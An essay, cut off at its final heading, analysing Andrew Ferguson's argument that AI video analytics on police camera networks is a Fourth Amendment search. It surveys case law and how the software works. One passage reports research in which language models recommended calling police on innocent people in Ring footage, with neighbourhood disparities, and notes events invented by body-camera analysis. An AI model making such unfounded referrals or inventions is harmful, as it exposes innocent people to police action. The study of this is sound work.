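# Andrew Guthrie Ferguson on video analytics and AI-searchable camera footage

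## Ferguson's question and the law of being watched in public

Video analytics is software that turns camera footage into data by identifying, classifying, matching and tracking what appears in it. Police departments in the United States run it on networks of street cameras, often from a Real-Time Crime Center, a command room that combines camera feeds, licence plate readers and other sensors in one system. An analyst can search the footage for every white van or every man with an umbrella, then trace the earlier movements of one of them across the city. An officer may watch a street without a warrant, but it is unsettled whether the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution also allows a police department to use software to index everyone on it.

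Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, takes up the question in his *Texas Law Review* article *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision* (2025). He has written about police technology for more than a decade. GW Law's list of his publications (2025) includes a 2012 article on predictive policing, the book *The Rise of Big Data Policing* (2017), and later work on facial recognition, city sensors and AI-assisted police reports. It also includes a scholars' brief supporting the defendant in *Carpenter v. United States*, one of the decisions his argument relies on most.

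Ferguson argues that running video analytics on a citywide camera network is a "search" in the constitutional sense, even though watching the same feeds by eye is not. His first point is that the decisions allowing police to watch people in public leave the question open, because the software does something other than watch. He then makes the more ambitious argument that the Supreme Court's recent decisions on digital tracking compel the conclusion that this is a search. Because the software indexes everybody before police can get a warrant, he thinks the present use of these systems is probably unconstitutional. He calls the claim "admittedly bold and contestable" and would rather see legislatures settle the matter. Under his argument, police could still watch their cameras with the analytics switched off.

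### What makes something a search

The Fourth Amendment protects "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against "unreasonable searches and seizures". Its second clause, which Bomboy (2026) quotes in *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection*, sets the requirements for a warrant, a judge's written permission to search. The police must show probable cause, meaning good reason to believe that the search will find evidence of a crime. The warrant must also specify the place they will search and the things they will seize. This requirement, called particularity, rules out a warrant to search everything for anything incriminating.

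None of this applies unless the police have "searched". If a court finds that they have not, they needed no suspicion and no judge's approval, and the Fourth Amendment does not prevent them from doing the same thing to anyone else. If they have searched, they needed a warrant or one of a few recognised exceptions. Without either, a defendant can ask the court to suppress the evidence, which means keeping it out of the trial. Much of the argument over police technology is therefore about whether using it counts as a search.

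Courts recognise two kinds of search. One is a physical intrusion on a protected place or thing to gather information. The other is an invasion of a "reasonable expectation of privacy". The second test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Katz v. United States* (1967). FBI agents suspected Charles Katz of phoning gambling information from Los Angeles to Miami and Boston, so they fixed a recording device to the outside of the public telephone booth he used. The government pointed out that its agents never entered the booth and that anyone could see Katz inside, since the booth was partly glass. The Court held that the agents had still conducted a search, because Katz had shut the door to keep out "the uninvited ear", not to avoid being seen.

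Lawyers on both sides have drawn on *Katz* ever since because the opinion supports both. What a person "knowingly exposes to the public" is not protected, even at home, but what he tries to keep private may be protected "even in an area accessible to the public". Courts now apply the two-part test from Justice Harlan's separate opinion, which requires that the person actually expected privacy and that society is prepared to accept that expectation as reasonable.

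*Katz* also shows that the purpose of a warrant is to have a judge review the grounds and scope of a search beforehand. The agents recorded only while Katz was using the booth and tried to hear only his side of the calls. The justices accepted that a judge could properly have authorised this surveillance, but they reversed the conviction because the agents had set the limits themselves, without a judge's prior review.

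### The traditional canon

Ferguson uses "traditional canon" for *Katz* and the decisions that followed it up to the 1990s, in which the U.S. Supreme Court found little privacy in what people expose in public. Two of them concern aircraft. In one, *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), police in Santa Clara had an anonymous tip about marijuana in a back garden, but a six-foot fence and a ten-foot fence blocked their view. They hired a private plane, flew over at 1,000 feet, recognised the plants and used what they had seen to get a warrant. Five justices held that the flight was not a search, since anyone flying over who glanced down could have seen the same thing. Justice Powell, writing for the four dissenters, said the majority's case rested on the single fact that the public may travel in the airspace.

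In the other aircraft case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Florida v. Riley* (1989), the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, used a helicopter after a similar anonymous tip. An officer circling at 400 feet looked through gaps in a greenhouse roof and saw what he took to be marijuana. The police won again, but no opinion commanded a majority. Four justices thought it enough that the helicopter was flying lawfully and that nothing suggested such flights were rare. Justice O'Connor, whose vote decided the case, objected that air safety rules have nothing to do with privacy. She asked whether members of the public fly at that height often enough that nobody could reasonably expect to go unseen. On her view, the constitutional answer depends on what other people habitually do, so it can change as their habits change.

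The decision closest to the tracking of people through a city is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Knotts* (1983). Minnesota agents used a beeper, a small radio transmitter, hidden in a five-gallon drum of chloroform to follow the car carrying the drum. They lost the signal, but about an hour later they used a receiver in a helicopter to trace it to a cabin near Shell Lake, Wisconsin. After watching the cabin intermittently for three days, they got a warrant to search it. The Court upheld the tracking, holding that a driver on public roads has "no reasonable expectation of privacy in his movements from one place to another" and that police may use technology to enhance their natural senses.

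Taken alone, that sentence would defeat Ferguson's argument, but the justices limited the beeper decision. The defendant in *Knotts* had warned that the government's position would permit round-the-clock surveillance of any citizen, and the justices declined to rule on that. If "dragnet type law enforcement practices" ever came about, they wrote, there would be time enough to decide whether different principles applied.

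The last part of the canon is the third-party doctrine, which concerns information rather than places. Under this doctrine, a person who voluntarily gives information to someone else loses any expectation of privacy in it against the government. The Court applied this to bank records and to the records of calls from a home telephone, and it treated confidences to a friend who turns out to be an informer in much the same way. Ferguson includes the doctrine because it follows the same reasoning as the street cases, that people who voluntarily expose something give up their claim to privacy in it.

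### The "digital is different" cases

Ferguson contrasts this canon with three later decisions, which he calls the "digital is different" cases. In the first, *United States v. Jones* (2012), police attached a GPS tracker to Antoine Jones's Jeep without a valid warrant and recorded its movements for 28 days. The majority held that attaching the device was a search because it was a physical intrusion made to gather information. Five justices endorsed a different ground, but the holding rested only on the physical intrusion, so it would not apply to a camera on a public building.

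The five votes that matter to Ferguson come from two concurring opinions, neither of which was binding law in 2012. Justice Alito, joined by three colleagues, thought the trespass was irrelevant. He accepted short-term monitoring on public streets, but wrote that people do not expect the police to log a car's every movement for weeks, mainly because the police never could. He thought the line "was surely crossed before the 4-week mark". Justice Sotomayor, who also joined the majority, would ask whether people expect the government to record and combine their movements in a way that reveals their politics, religion and sexual habits.

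*Riley v. California* (2014), which is unrelated to the Florida greenhouse case, concerned the search of a phone rather than observation in public. Police arrested David Riley and searched his smartphone without a warrant, relying on the old rule that officers may search whatever an arrested person is carrying. They found a photograph that prosecutors used to link him to a shooting. The Court held unanimously that the rule did not cover phones. A phone can hold thousands of photographs marked with dates and locations, from which someone could reconstruct a private life, whereas a wallet might hold one or two. The case is useful for Ferguson's purposes because the Court refused to apply a rule about physical objects to data merely on the ground that the officer's act looked the same.

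*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) brought these strands together. Mobile phones constantly connect to nearby towers, and phone companies keep the resulting location records. Police suspected Timothy Carpenter of organising a string of robberies and obtained his records without a warrant; they placed him at the robbed shops at the right times. Five justices held that this was a search, although he had been moving about in public and although a third party already held the data. They adopted the reasoning of the *Jones* concurrences, that people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in "the whole of their physical movements", and they stressed that such records let police go back in time to retrace someone who was not under suspicion when the records were made. Accounts of the case differ on its length. The records covered 127 days; Ferguson speaks of seven, the span to which the Court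 tied its holding. (In June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, the Court found a search in police access to about two hours of phone location data, as NC Criminal Law reported in *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026).)

The *Carpenter* majority also said that it was not calling into question "conventional surveillance techniques and tools, such as security cameras", a line that any defender of police cameras will quote. Ferguson accepts that *Carpenter* does not threaten ordinary cameras, so his argument depends on video analytics being different from them.

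### Eighteen months of pole cameras

The clearest example of how lower courts handle the conflict between the two lines of cases is *United States v. Travis Tuggle* (2021), decided by the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. Without a warrant, investigators of a methamphetamine ring in Illinois mounted three cameras on utility poles near Travis Tuggle's house and recorded its exterior day and night for about eighteen months. Agents could zoom, pan and tilt the cameras remotely, and watch the footage live or later. They counted more than 100 suspected deliveries. Tuggle moved to suppress the footage, lost, and received a 30-year sentence.

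The appeals judges affirmed. Leaving aside how long the cameras ran, they thought the case easy, because cameras are in general public use, the police had a right to put these where they did, and they recorded only what any passer-by could have seen. The duration troubled the judges more. Tuggle relied on the "mosaic theory", the idea that many separately innocent observations can add up to a search because together they reveal more than each does alone. The judges doubted that Supreme Court precedent obliged them to apply the theory, and held that Tuggle would lose even if it did. The fixed cameras had captured "an important sliver" of his life, but not where he went, whom he met in public or which businesses he used. The agents also could not retrace his earlier movements, because there was no footage from before they decided to install the cameras.

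Both of those distinctions weigh against a citywide system, which follows people from camera to camera and stores footage of them before anyone suspects them of anything. The judges expressly set aside "the thorny questions presented by a pre-existing network of government cameras". *Tuggle* is therefore weaker authority against Ferguson than its result suggests, though it is not authority for him either.

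The judges were unusually unhappy with their own conclusion. Their opinion opens with a near future in which doorbells, vehicles, traffic lights and police uniforms all carry cameras, "a constellation of ubiquitous public and private cameras accessible to the government", from which officials could learn people's jobs, friends and routines. The judges rejected the argument that the government may use a machine to do whatever an officer could have done in theory, because agents could not realistically have sat on top of three poles for eighteen months. They also described a circularity in the *Katz* test. As a technology spreads, people come to expect it, and once they expect it, they have no reasonable expectation of privacy against it. The protection can therefore wear away if the government waits long enough. Justice O'Connor's question about how often the public flies at 400 feet has the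 same weakness.

In *Unmanned Stakeouts*, Khabbaz (2022) criticised the Supreme Court's refusal to hear Tuggle's appeal as a missed chance to update the doctrine. Another defendant asked the same appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, to reconsider its rule, but the court kept it in *United States of America v. Charles House* (2024).

### Four assumptions in the older cases

Decisions about planes and beepers are hard to reconcile with decisions about phones. Ferguson attributes this to four assumptions the justices made in the traditional cases.

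One assumption in these cases was that the observer was human. In 1967, a person could guard against what other people could see and hear, so it made sense to measure privacy by that. The overflight opinions repeatedly refer to the "naked eye", and in *Ciraolo* the justices noted that the officer's own observation, not his photograph, had supported the warrant. But the assumption was never absolute. On the same day as *Ciraolo*, the Court decided *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States*, allowing the government to photograph a 2,000-acre factory site with an aerial mapping camera while warning that more sophisticated equipment, such as satellites, might require a warrant.

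They also assumed a single surveillance tool. A beeper tracked one drum and a recorder picked up conversations in one telephone booth, so courts never had to develop terms for a system that combines many sources, each making the others more revealing.

The time surveillance took limited what police could do, and nobody needed to write those limits into the law. Keeping a helicopter over a house for a month would have cost a fortune. Police had no record of where every car in a city had been, and an officer looking for someone on a security tape had to watch it in close to real time.

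Finally, the justices assumed they could identify a specific act as the search. An officer planted a device or flew over a garden, and the court asked whether that act was lawful. *Carpenter* had already made this harder, because the phone companies recorded Carpenter's movements before the police asked for them. The majority treated the government's acquisition of the records as the search. That answer helps much less when the police own the cameras and collect footage continuously.

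## How software analyses footage, and why Ferguson says this is not watching

A computer processes a frame of video as a grid of pixels, with numbers for the colour of each one. Suppose a man in a red shirt walks past a street camera. To find him, the software uses sharp contrasts between neighbouring pixels, which suggest edges, and certain arrangements of edges, which suggest a person. It can separate his outline from the pavement and the parked cars. It then labels him "person", "man", "red shirt" and "walking".

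The labels come from classifiers, programs that estimate the probability that an image shows a particular thing. Idrees, Shah and Surette (2018), in *Enhancing camera surveillance using computer vision*, explain that developers train a classifier on pictures that people have labelled, some with the object and some without. They can then run it on unlabelled pictures. Because the output is a probability, someone has to decide how high it must be before the system reports, say, a handgun.

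The software follows the man from frame to frame by comparing numerical summaries of his appearance, which work like fingerprints but are less distinctive. Tracking works well if he stands out from the background and less well if similar-looking people cross in front of him. The system then stores an entry for him, which Ferguson says covers his clothing, hair colour, direction and speed, with the time and date. An analyst looking for men in red shirts can search these entries instead of watching the video. BriefCam, which several US police departments use, can also show people who passed at different times together in one scene, so an analyst can review a day's relevant footage in minutes.

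Finding the same man on another camera is harder, because the light and the angle change. *ReXCam* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual method, which uses a neural network, a program whose output depends on a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. The network turns a picture of the wanted man, and each picture in a gallery from other cameras, into a list of numbers. The software then ranks the gallery pictures by how close their lists are to his. Often it has little except clothing to compare. When the researchers searched all the footage from eight cameras at Duke University, 51% of the matches were correct. Searching only the cameras and moments where the person was likely to appear next raised that share to 90%.

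### Faces, plates and behaviour

Even simple labels can be wrong. BriefCam sorts people into "man", "woman" and "child", and Ferguson cites a warning from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, that such categories can misidentify transgender, nonbinary and disabled people. An analyst searching for a woman may then miss her.

Facial recognition software converts features such as the distance between the eyes into a "faceprint", compares it with a database of known people's faceprints and returns close matches. It works less well on street footage, where faces are often badly lit, blurred or turned away. Developers trained early systems mostly on pictures of white men, and those systems made more mistakes with Black and brown women. Ferguson notes that facial recognition has led to several false arrests. In New Orleans, the authorities dropped charges against a man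 whom AI had misidentified, according to the corrections to the Center for Humane Technology's podcast *Flock is Just the Beginning* (2026), on which Ferguson was a guest.

Licence plates are easier because the software only has to read a short string of standard characters, which police can link to a record of the owner. One misread character can still lead police to the wrong car, and a correct reading does not show who was driving. NPR's *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening* reported that many readers now also record the make, model and colour. Police can search such records in a national database run by Flock Safety, the best-known seller of plate readers.

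Behaviour is the most error-prone category. Developers train software on videos of fights or robberies, but an assault and a vigorous hug can involve similar movements, and Ferguson adds that software might mistake a football tackle for a fight. Any one camera also records few serious crimes, so the software has few examples to learn from. In 2018, Idrees and colleagues put the accuracy of action recognition above 90% on easy test sets but around 60% on hard ones, which is low enough to overwhelm police with false alarms.

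### What police do with it

Nobody has a verified count of Real-Time Crime Centers. Ferguson's article cites an estimate of 135 in 2023. On the podcast in September 2026, he said they were in 300 cities. The centres' own national association gives the same figure, but Center for Humane Technology pointed out that EFF puts the number at 150. The figures may differ partly because people are counting different things. Police1, a news site for police officers, gives an estimate of around 300 agencies with "a centralized technology hub".

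Ferguson limits his argument to networks of hundreds or thousands of cameras with analytics running, and neither figure shows how many cities have one. Chicago has linked more than 32,000 cameras, while other cities cover only their downtown or a few "high crime" areas. But the software is becoming easier to buy. *Surveillance, Profits, and the Police* (Stanley and Yu, 2026), a report for the American Civil Liberties Union, describes how Axon, Flock and Motorola Solutions are competing to combine a police department's cameras, plate readers, emergency calls and records in one platform, and to sell AI tools for analysing them.

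Ferguson divides police use into three kinds. One is the virtual patrol, in which officers watch live feeds from the command room, moving from street to street or turning to a camera near an emergency call. A 2024 case from Arizona, described in the Police Executive Research Forum's column *Real-time crime centers are transforming policing* (2026), shows how useful live monitoring can be. Police in Scottsdale were looking for a man suspected of stabbing two women in nearby cities. Plate readers tracked his stolen vehicle into Scottsdale, and staff turned traffic cameras to find it, then used a shopping mall's cameras and a drone to guide officers to him. Software read the plates, but people did much of the rest by looking at screens. People are not good at doing this for long, and Idrees and colleagues cite research showing that those who monitor many feeds miss more than they notice, even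 when they are paying attention.

A retrospective query starts after the event. In 2019 the actor Jussie Smollett told Chicago police that two masked men had attacked him. No camera had recorded the alleged attack, but police picked out two suspects elsewhere on the network. They traced the suspects' movements backwards, through video from a vehicle and from public and private cameras on the North Side, until they could identify the men. The two, who were brothers, later said Smollett had paid them to stage the attack. Ferguson presents this as a success for video analytics. However, he takes the police account of the tracing from a BriefCam brochure, and the account does not show how much the software contributed and how much detectives found by watching.

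To illustrate anomaly alerts, Ferguson imagines police trying to catch whoever is dumping waste illegally along a river. Posting officers there for weeks would be expensive, but software could alert them whenever a truck appears on the bank. When he wrote, departments used such alerts mainly in places like parks and parking lots, where any movement at night is unusual. Programmers find it much harder to define in advance what looks suspicious across a whole city.

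An alert can also be about a person. From 2023, police officers in New Orleans received phone notifications when facial recognition software matched a face to a wanted list, with the person's location. The alerts came from about 200 cameras that residents and businesses had installed on private property and that fed a nonprofit called Project NOLA. A 2022 city ordinance had limited police use of facial recognition to specific violent crimes and required trained examiners to oversee it, but it was written on the assumption that the police would do the searching. According to The Marshall Project's *How AI-Powered Police Forces Watch Your Every Move*, the system had contributed to dozens of arrests by the time the police department said it would suspend the alerts, shortly before *The Washington Post* published an investigation.

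### The man in the red shirt

Ferguson's main example compares the same scene with and without the software. Without it, an officer in a command room watches a man in a red shirt walk down Main Street. She sees what she could have seen from the pavement. Ferguson accepts that this is probably not a search under the older cases.

In the second version, the officer does the same thing, except for turning on video analytics software. The software breaks the picture down into labels, including man, red shirt, trousers, hair colour, direction, speed and time. It saves these with the labels for every other object on the city's cameras. It compares the man with other men and other red shirts across the network, including in footage that may go back weeks or months, and checks whether he matches any preset alert. It can then plot where the shirt has been and overlay its appearances on one screen.

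Someone standing behind her would see no difference between the two scenes. Ferguson argues that a court should look at what the software does as well as what the officer does. He applies this to all three police uses because he thinks the same process underlies each one. He does not claim that the difference alone makes the second scene a legal search.

The example is close to a real product, Veritone's Track, which follows people by body size, gender, hair, clothing and accessories, and can follow someone wearing a mask. The Marshall Project notes that because Track does not use biometric data such as faces, it falls outside most laws that restrict police identification technology.

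### Does recognition search stored pictures?

Ferguson wrongly writes that a computer recognises a bicycle by searching "a dataset of previously labeled and stored images" for a match. He considers this the most important technical point for the Fourth Amendment, because it would make all recognition a search through stored data. In the red shirt example, he therefore counts the training pictures among the data that the software searches.

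A trained neural network does not work this way. Training uses labelled pictures to adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output. After that, the network calculates a label from the new image and the weights alone. The developer could delete every training picture and the camera would still label bicycles. One of Ferguson's own footnotes quotes IPVM, a research group that tests security equipment, as saying that most products finish learning before installation and then use a fixed model.

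Benschop, Meo and colleagues (2025) tested a newer approach in *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video*. Models with fixed weights described surveillance clips in words, and a second program chose the category that best fitted each description. The researchers could add a new kind of event just by typing its name, without storing pictures of it.

Some recognition does work as Ferguson describes. Facial recognition compares a face with stored faceprints. Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, built a system for UK police that identifies a seized knife by comparing its photograph with about 25,000 labelled images of 543 kinds of knife. But labelling a shirt as red requires no such comparison, and in that respect it is more like an officer recognising a red shirt than Ferguson allows.

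Ferguson's stronger point is that the software creates a searchable entry for everyone in the footage, which an officer watching a street does not do. That difference remains even if the software doesn't consult its training pictures when it recognises something. When an analyst asks for every red shirt since Monday, the software searches stored records of people who were not under suspicion when the cameras recorded them. Matching a man across cameras also means comparing his picture with pictures of other people.

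Ferguson also overstates how much of the matching has to be continuous. He argues that the software must constantly compare everything with everything else, so that a virtual patrol involves the same retrospective search as an investigation. As a counterexample, *ReXCam* starts tracking only when someone supplies a picture of the person to find, and it skips the cameras where that person is unlikely to appear. A department could therefore leave cross-camera matching off until an officer requests it. But a system that offers instant searches of last month's footage has to label everyone in that footage beforehand. How closely a city fits Ferguson's description depends on which system it has bought and how the system is set up.

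### Questions in plain language

Older systems let an analyst choose from a fixed list of objects, colours and clothing. Vision-language models, which process images and text together, remove that limit. An analyst could ask for a dark SUV with rear bumper damage even if nobody had created a category for damaged bumpers. This lets police search for more kinds of detail after an event.

The same models can also answer questions that call for judgement. Ferguson predicts that crime centres will use them to spot crimes without human involvement, and he cites an early test by Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024), *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*. The researchers took 928 videos, each showing one person, from Amazon's Ring home cameras in the Los Angeles, San Francisco and New York areas. They gave up to ten frames from each video to GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude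 3 Sonnet. In separate questions, they asked the models whether a crime was happening and whether someone should call the police, and repeated each question three times.

Human annotators had found a theft or break-in in 39% of the videos. Gemini never answered that a crime was happening, while GPT-4 gave that answer in 0.5% of its answers and Claude in about 12%. Yet Gemini and Claude recommended calling the police in about 45% of cases. GPT-4 refused to answer the police question about four times in five, and 20% of the answers it did give were yes. The table shows how often each model recommended calling the police when the annotators had seen no crime.

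| Model | "Call the police" when there was no crime |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (refusals excluded) | 11.9% |
| Gemini 1.0 | 38.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 43.0% |

The models often disagreed with each other; GPT-4 and Claude gave different types of answer on 77% of the videos they could be compared on. Darker skin did not make any of the models more likely to recommend calling the police. After controlling for the activity and other factors, Jain and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Gemini recommended calling the police less often in whiter areas, although nobody had told the models where the videos came from. But in videos that showed a crime, Gemini recommended calling the police more often in majority-white areas (65% against 52%).

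These models are now several generations old, so the percentages don't describe current ones. Ferguson uses the study to argue that two cities could get different alerts from the same events because they had bought different models. The newer tests show what kinds of error remain, though they do not repeat the Ring experiment. In 2025, Benschop and colleagues tested four small open models on clips that showed either a fight or ordinary activity. The models classified 82% to 86% of the clips correctly, with false-positive rates between 8.5% and 24.5%. False alarms at those rates would be a serious problem on a city network, where almost all footage shows nothing criminal.

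In *VESSI*, Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could reduce the footage that people have to review. They took one frame per second from 950 videos of crimes and accidents and asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the frame showed fighting. The most reliable of four small models flagged something potentially relevant in more than 66% of the videos and cut review time by more than 85%. But the dataset did not mark which frames showed the event, so a flag may have been wrong. An investigator relying on the flags could also have missed events in the unflagged videos.

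The most demanding of these tests used 27 recordings from UK police body cameras, totalling 118 minutes. Mustafa and Husain compared three models from 2026 with their own system, which combined several models. Their system came first on five of six measures, but the footage did not support 13.6% of the events the system reported, and the system attributed 27.7% of the utterances to the wrong kind of speaker. The sample was small and weighted towards serious incidents, and body cameras move in ways that street cameras do not. All three newer tests also used weaker models than the best available in late 2026. Even so, an invented event in a police record is a different problem from a mislabelled shirt, because an officer may act on it without watching the footage.

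On the podcast, Ferguson also talked about police using AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own. The Center for Humane Technology later clarified that he was describing a tool police might use in the future, not one they use today. According to PERF, officers and civilian analysts still largely run the crime centres, though some agencies have begun to automate parts of the work.

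## The argument that analysing citywide footage is a search

Courts have rejected challenges to public security cameras for decades, and Ferguson does not ask them to rule differently. In *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision*, he argues first that neither those rulings nor the older cases they rely on decide whether video analytics is a search, and then that it is one under *Jones* and *Carpenter*. A judge who accepted only the first argument could still rule for the police.

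### Why the older cases may not apply

The usual defence of police cameras is that people on a street knowingly expose themselves to view, and so give up any claim to privacy there. Ferguson replies that someone who knows she may be seen has not agreed to let a police program classify her, match her with other footage and keep the results for months. Most people do not know that software does this, so he thinks it is a stretch to say they accept it.

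*Knotts* is a problem for that reply. The driver in that case had not agreed to a beeper either, and the police won because anyone could have watched the car. A city could also weaken an argument from public ignorance by advertising its software, which is the circularity that troubled the judges in *Tuggle*. Ferguson gets better support from *Carpenter*, where the majority denied that people voluntarily expose a full record of their movements just by using a phone. But *Carpenter* was about phones, and he still has to show that it applies to streets.

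Defenders of the cameras also point out that a camera records only what an officer on the pavement could see. Ferguson answers that the Supreme Court measured privacy against human abilities in the aircraft and beeper cases. He distinguishes tools that enhance a human sense, such as flashlights and telescopes, from "superpowers", such as seeing through a wall, and he thinks cataloguing a whole city is a superpower. He cites *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), in which the Court held that police had searched a house by pointing a thermal imager at it from outside. But *Kyllo* protected a home, and the justices in *Knotts* expressly allowed police to improve on their natural senses. Ferguson concedes that no decision explicitly limits the older rule to what people can see unaided.

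Finally, Ferguson rejects the claim that nothing private happens in public, which he thinks is false of someone standing outside an abortion clinic, a chemotherapy centre or a psychologist's office. He admits that a short virtual patrol might reveal nothing so personal. But he argues that judging the patrol by the few minutes an officer spends watching is misleading, because the software labels everyone in view and keeps the records for weeks or months.

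Ferguson also has to address the *Carpenter* majority's assurance that its ruling did not call into question "conventional" tools such as security cameras. Lower courts have relied on this assurance, including a Massachusetts court that cited it in 2020 in support of the "traditional nontargeted use of video cameras". Ferguson replies that a ruling about a camera does not decide a case about software that identifies and tracks people across a network. The word "conventional" offers his argument some support, but the justices did not define it, and video analytics could become conventional as more cities buy it.

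I think this first step succeeds because Ferguson claims so little for it. At this stage, he writes "Maybe it does, maybe it does not" about whether a network running analytics violates a reasonable expectation of privacy.

### From phone records to street cameras

The second step begins with Jones and Carpenter, who were both moving about in public when the police tracked them. Ferguson argues that video reveals more than either kind of tracking. Phone records can place a man near a shop, but a camera can also show what he did there. He reasons that if a searchable record of locations is protected, one that includes pictures must be too.

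The argument depends on how much of the city the cameras cover. A phone goes almost everywhere its owner does, including indoors, while a camera network records him only where there is a camera. Footage shows more detail at each place than phone location data does, but it may cover far fewer places. Ferguson's claim therefore applies only to large networks, though he does not say how many cameras are enough.

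The closest appellate decision supporting his argument is *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021). Baltimore police used a surveillance plane that could film the whole city for twelve hours at a time. The trial judge applied the older aircraft cases and ruled for the police, but the full Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland, Virginia and three other states, held that the surveillance was a search. The facts are closer to those of a camera network than the facts of *Carpenter* are, because the recordings were images of public places made for the police. But few camera networks cover a city as completely as a plane overhead.

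Ferguson uses seven factors to decide which other systems should count as searches. He published an early version, "Future-Proofing the Fourth Amendment", on the *Harvard Law Review*'s blog three days after *Carpenter*. He then developed the factors in three articles, covering facial recognition, sensors built into cities, and "persistent surveillance" such as Baltimore's plane. The table shows how he applies them to the three police uses of video analytics.

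| Factor | Retrospective query | Virtual patrol | Anomaly alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking of movements through physical space | Yes | Yes | Mostly no: it marks one moment |
| Permeation: people can hardly avoid the system | Yes | Yes | Partly: cameras are everywhere, but alerts are occasional |
| Arbitrariness: no judge limits whom police may look for | Yes | Yes | Less: someone sets the criteria in advance |
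| Retrospective search of stored data | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Aggregation of details into a picture of someone's life | Yes | Over time | Difficult |
| Harm to association, religion, dissent and other rights | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| Superhuman power | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Ferguson's argument is strongest for queries because they most resemble the use of phone records in *Carpenter*. An officer chooses a person and recovers weeks of that person's movements from a database. Ferguson notes that without a warrant requirement, the person could as easily be a politician or an ex-girlfriend as a suspect.

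Ferguson's argument is weakest for anomaly alerts. An alert for movement in a closed park concerns a place, reveals one moment, and leaves the individual officer little discretion. Some alerts are much more intrusive. The facial recognition alerts in New Orleans gave officers the location of a particular wanted person, so they worked more like a continuous query. Ferguson gives the example of an alert for people attending an anarchist group's meeting.

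The Supreme Court has not adopted these factors, and Ferguson calls each of them contestable. Other scholars have drawn different lists from the same cases. Matthew Tokson's, for instance, includes the cost of the surveillance and the number of people it affects. Ferguson does not explain how many factors a court must find, or how to weigh them when they conflict. He also leaves out whether the technology follows people into private places. This mattered a great deal in *Carpenter*, but street cameras generally cannot follow people there.

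### Virtual patrols

Ferguson gives two incompatible accounts of virtual patrols. He first says they are technologically the same as queries, because the software is always searching past data. In the next paragraph he says the main difference from a query is that "the retrospective nature of the tracking is lacking".

He may mean that the software looks at the past while the officer does not. Even so, the first account relies on his mistaken description of how the software recognises and matches things. But a patrol with analytics running does still add to an index that police can search later.

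Ferguson has a fallback argument that doesn't depend on police searching the past. He thinks the Supreme Court would object to a "virtual CSLI patrol" (CSLI is the phone location data from *Carpenter*), in which police skimmed through the live phone locations of everyone in America to see what people were doing. He thinks a patrol with object recognition is the same thing done with cameras. The comparison is useful, but a phone patrol would also show who was in whose house. An officer watching Main Street on camera doesn't learn that, and if she never uses the software's labels, she learns no more than she would with the software off.

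### What should a court judge?

Ferguson argues that a court should look at the whole system, not only at what one officer learned from it. He describes this as a choice of the "unit of surveillance", a term from his article on persistent surveillance. An alert about one person in a car park is a small intrusion if the unit is the information police obtained, but if the unit is the whole system, the court also has to consider everyone the cameras recorded to produce that alert.

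Ferguson argues that the justices in *Carpenter* focused on the tracking system as a whole rather than on the data about one man. The evidence against Carpenter showed only that he had been near some shops when they were robbed, which was incriminating but revealed little about his private life. The majority was more concerned that phone companies were logging the locations of 400 million devices, so police could trace anybody. This is a fair reading of why the justices were worried, but it is less clear that their worry changes what they called the search, which was still the government's acquisition of one man's records.

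An alert that reveals only a weapon is a good test of the idea because of *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), in which a state trooper stopped Roy Caballes for speeding and another walked a drug-detection dog around his car. The dog alerted at the trunk, where the troopers found marijuana. The Supreme Court held that a sniff during a lawful stop did not infringe the Fourth Amendment, because it would reveal only contraband, in which nobody has a legitimate privacy interest.

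If the court looks only at the result, a camera that alerts police to a gun and reveals nothing about anyone else seems close to a dog sniff. But the alert can reveal lawful conduct, which the justices thought a dog sniff did not do. Many Americans may lawfully carry a gun in public, and the camera cannot detect whether someone has a permit. The software might also mistake a stickball bat for a weapon, to use one of Ferguson's examples.

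The larger difference is that a camera network that detects guns may also keep a searchable index of clothing, vehicles and routes, which a drug dog cannot do. The police could not rely much on *Caballes* to justify those other functions. A city could avoid much of this problem by buying a detector that looks for guns and stores nothing else. Ferguson's case against that detector would be weak, particularly where carrying the gun was itself a crime.

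### Searching before anyone looks

Software does much of what Ferguson objects to without anyone watching. Orin Kerr, a Stanford law professor, has argued that a search of computer data occurs only when the results are exposed to human eyes. On this "exposure" view, the software can label every pedestrian in Chicago without searching any of them, as long as nobody looks at the labels.

Under this view, a query could still be a search when the analyst sees the results, and an alert could be one when it reaches an officer. But creating the index would not be a search, and neither would a patrol in which the officer saw only the live picture. Ferguson would therefore have to give up his claim that the system is searching everyone all the time, though his best case would survive.

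*United States v. Karo* (1984) gives the exposure view some support. The Supreme Court held that agents had not searched anyone by letting a buyer take a container with a beeper they were not yet monitoring, since they had not yet learned anything from it. But unlike an unmonitored beeper, which leaves no record, an unread index keeps the information until police want it.

Ferguson also answers the argument that police are not searching when an algorithm, programmed long before, makes all the decisions. He says it would be just as unconstitutional for police to program a computer to hack his Wi-Fi and read his notes as to do it themselves in real time. He also imagines police programming the cameras to recognise the Supreme Court justices. One alert might show a justice's car outside a chemotherapy centre, and another a visit to a wealthy benefactor. If automation put this outside the Fourth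 Amendment, police could escape the law by automating more.

This argument is convincing against the claim that software makes the police less responsible. It does not fully answer Kerr, because somebody eventually receives the alert in the example of the justices. To refute the exposure view, Ferguson needs to show that collecting and sorting the information is a search even if no officer reads it.

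### What *Chatrie* changed

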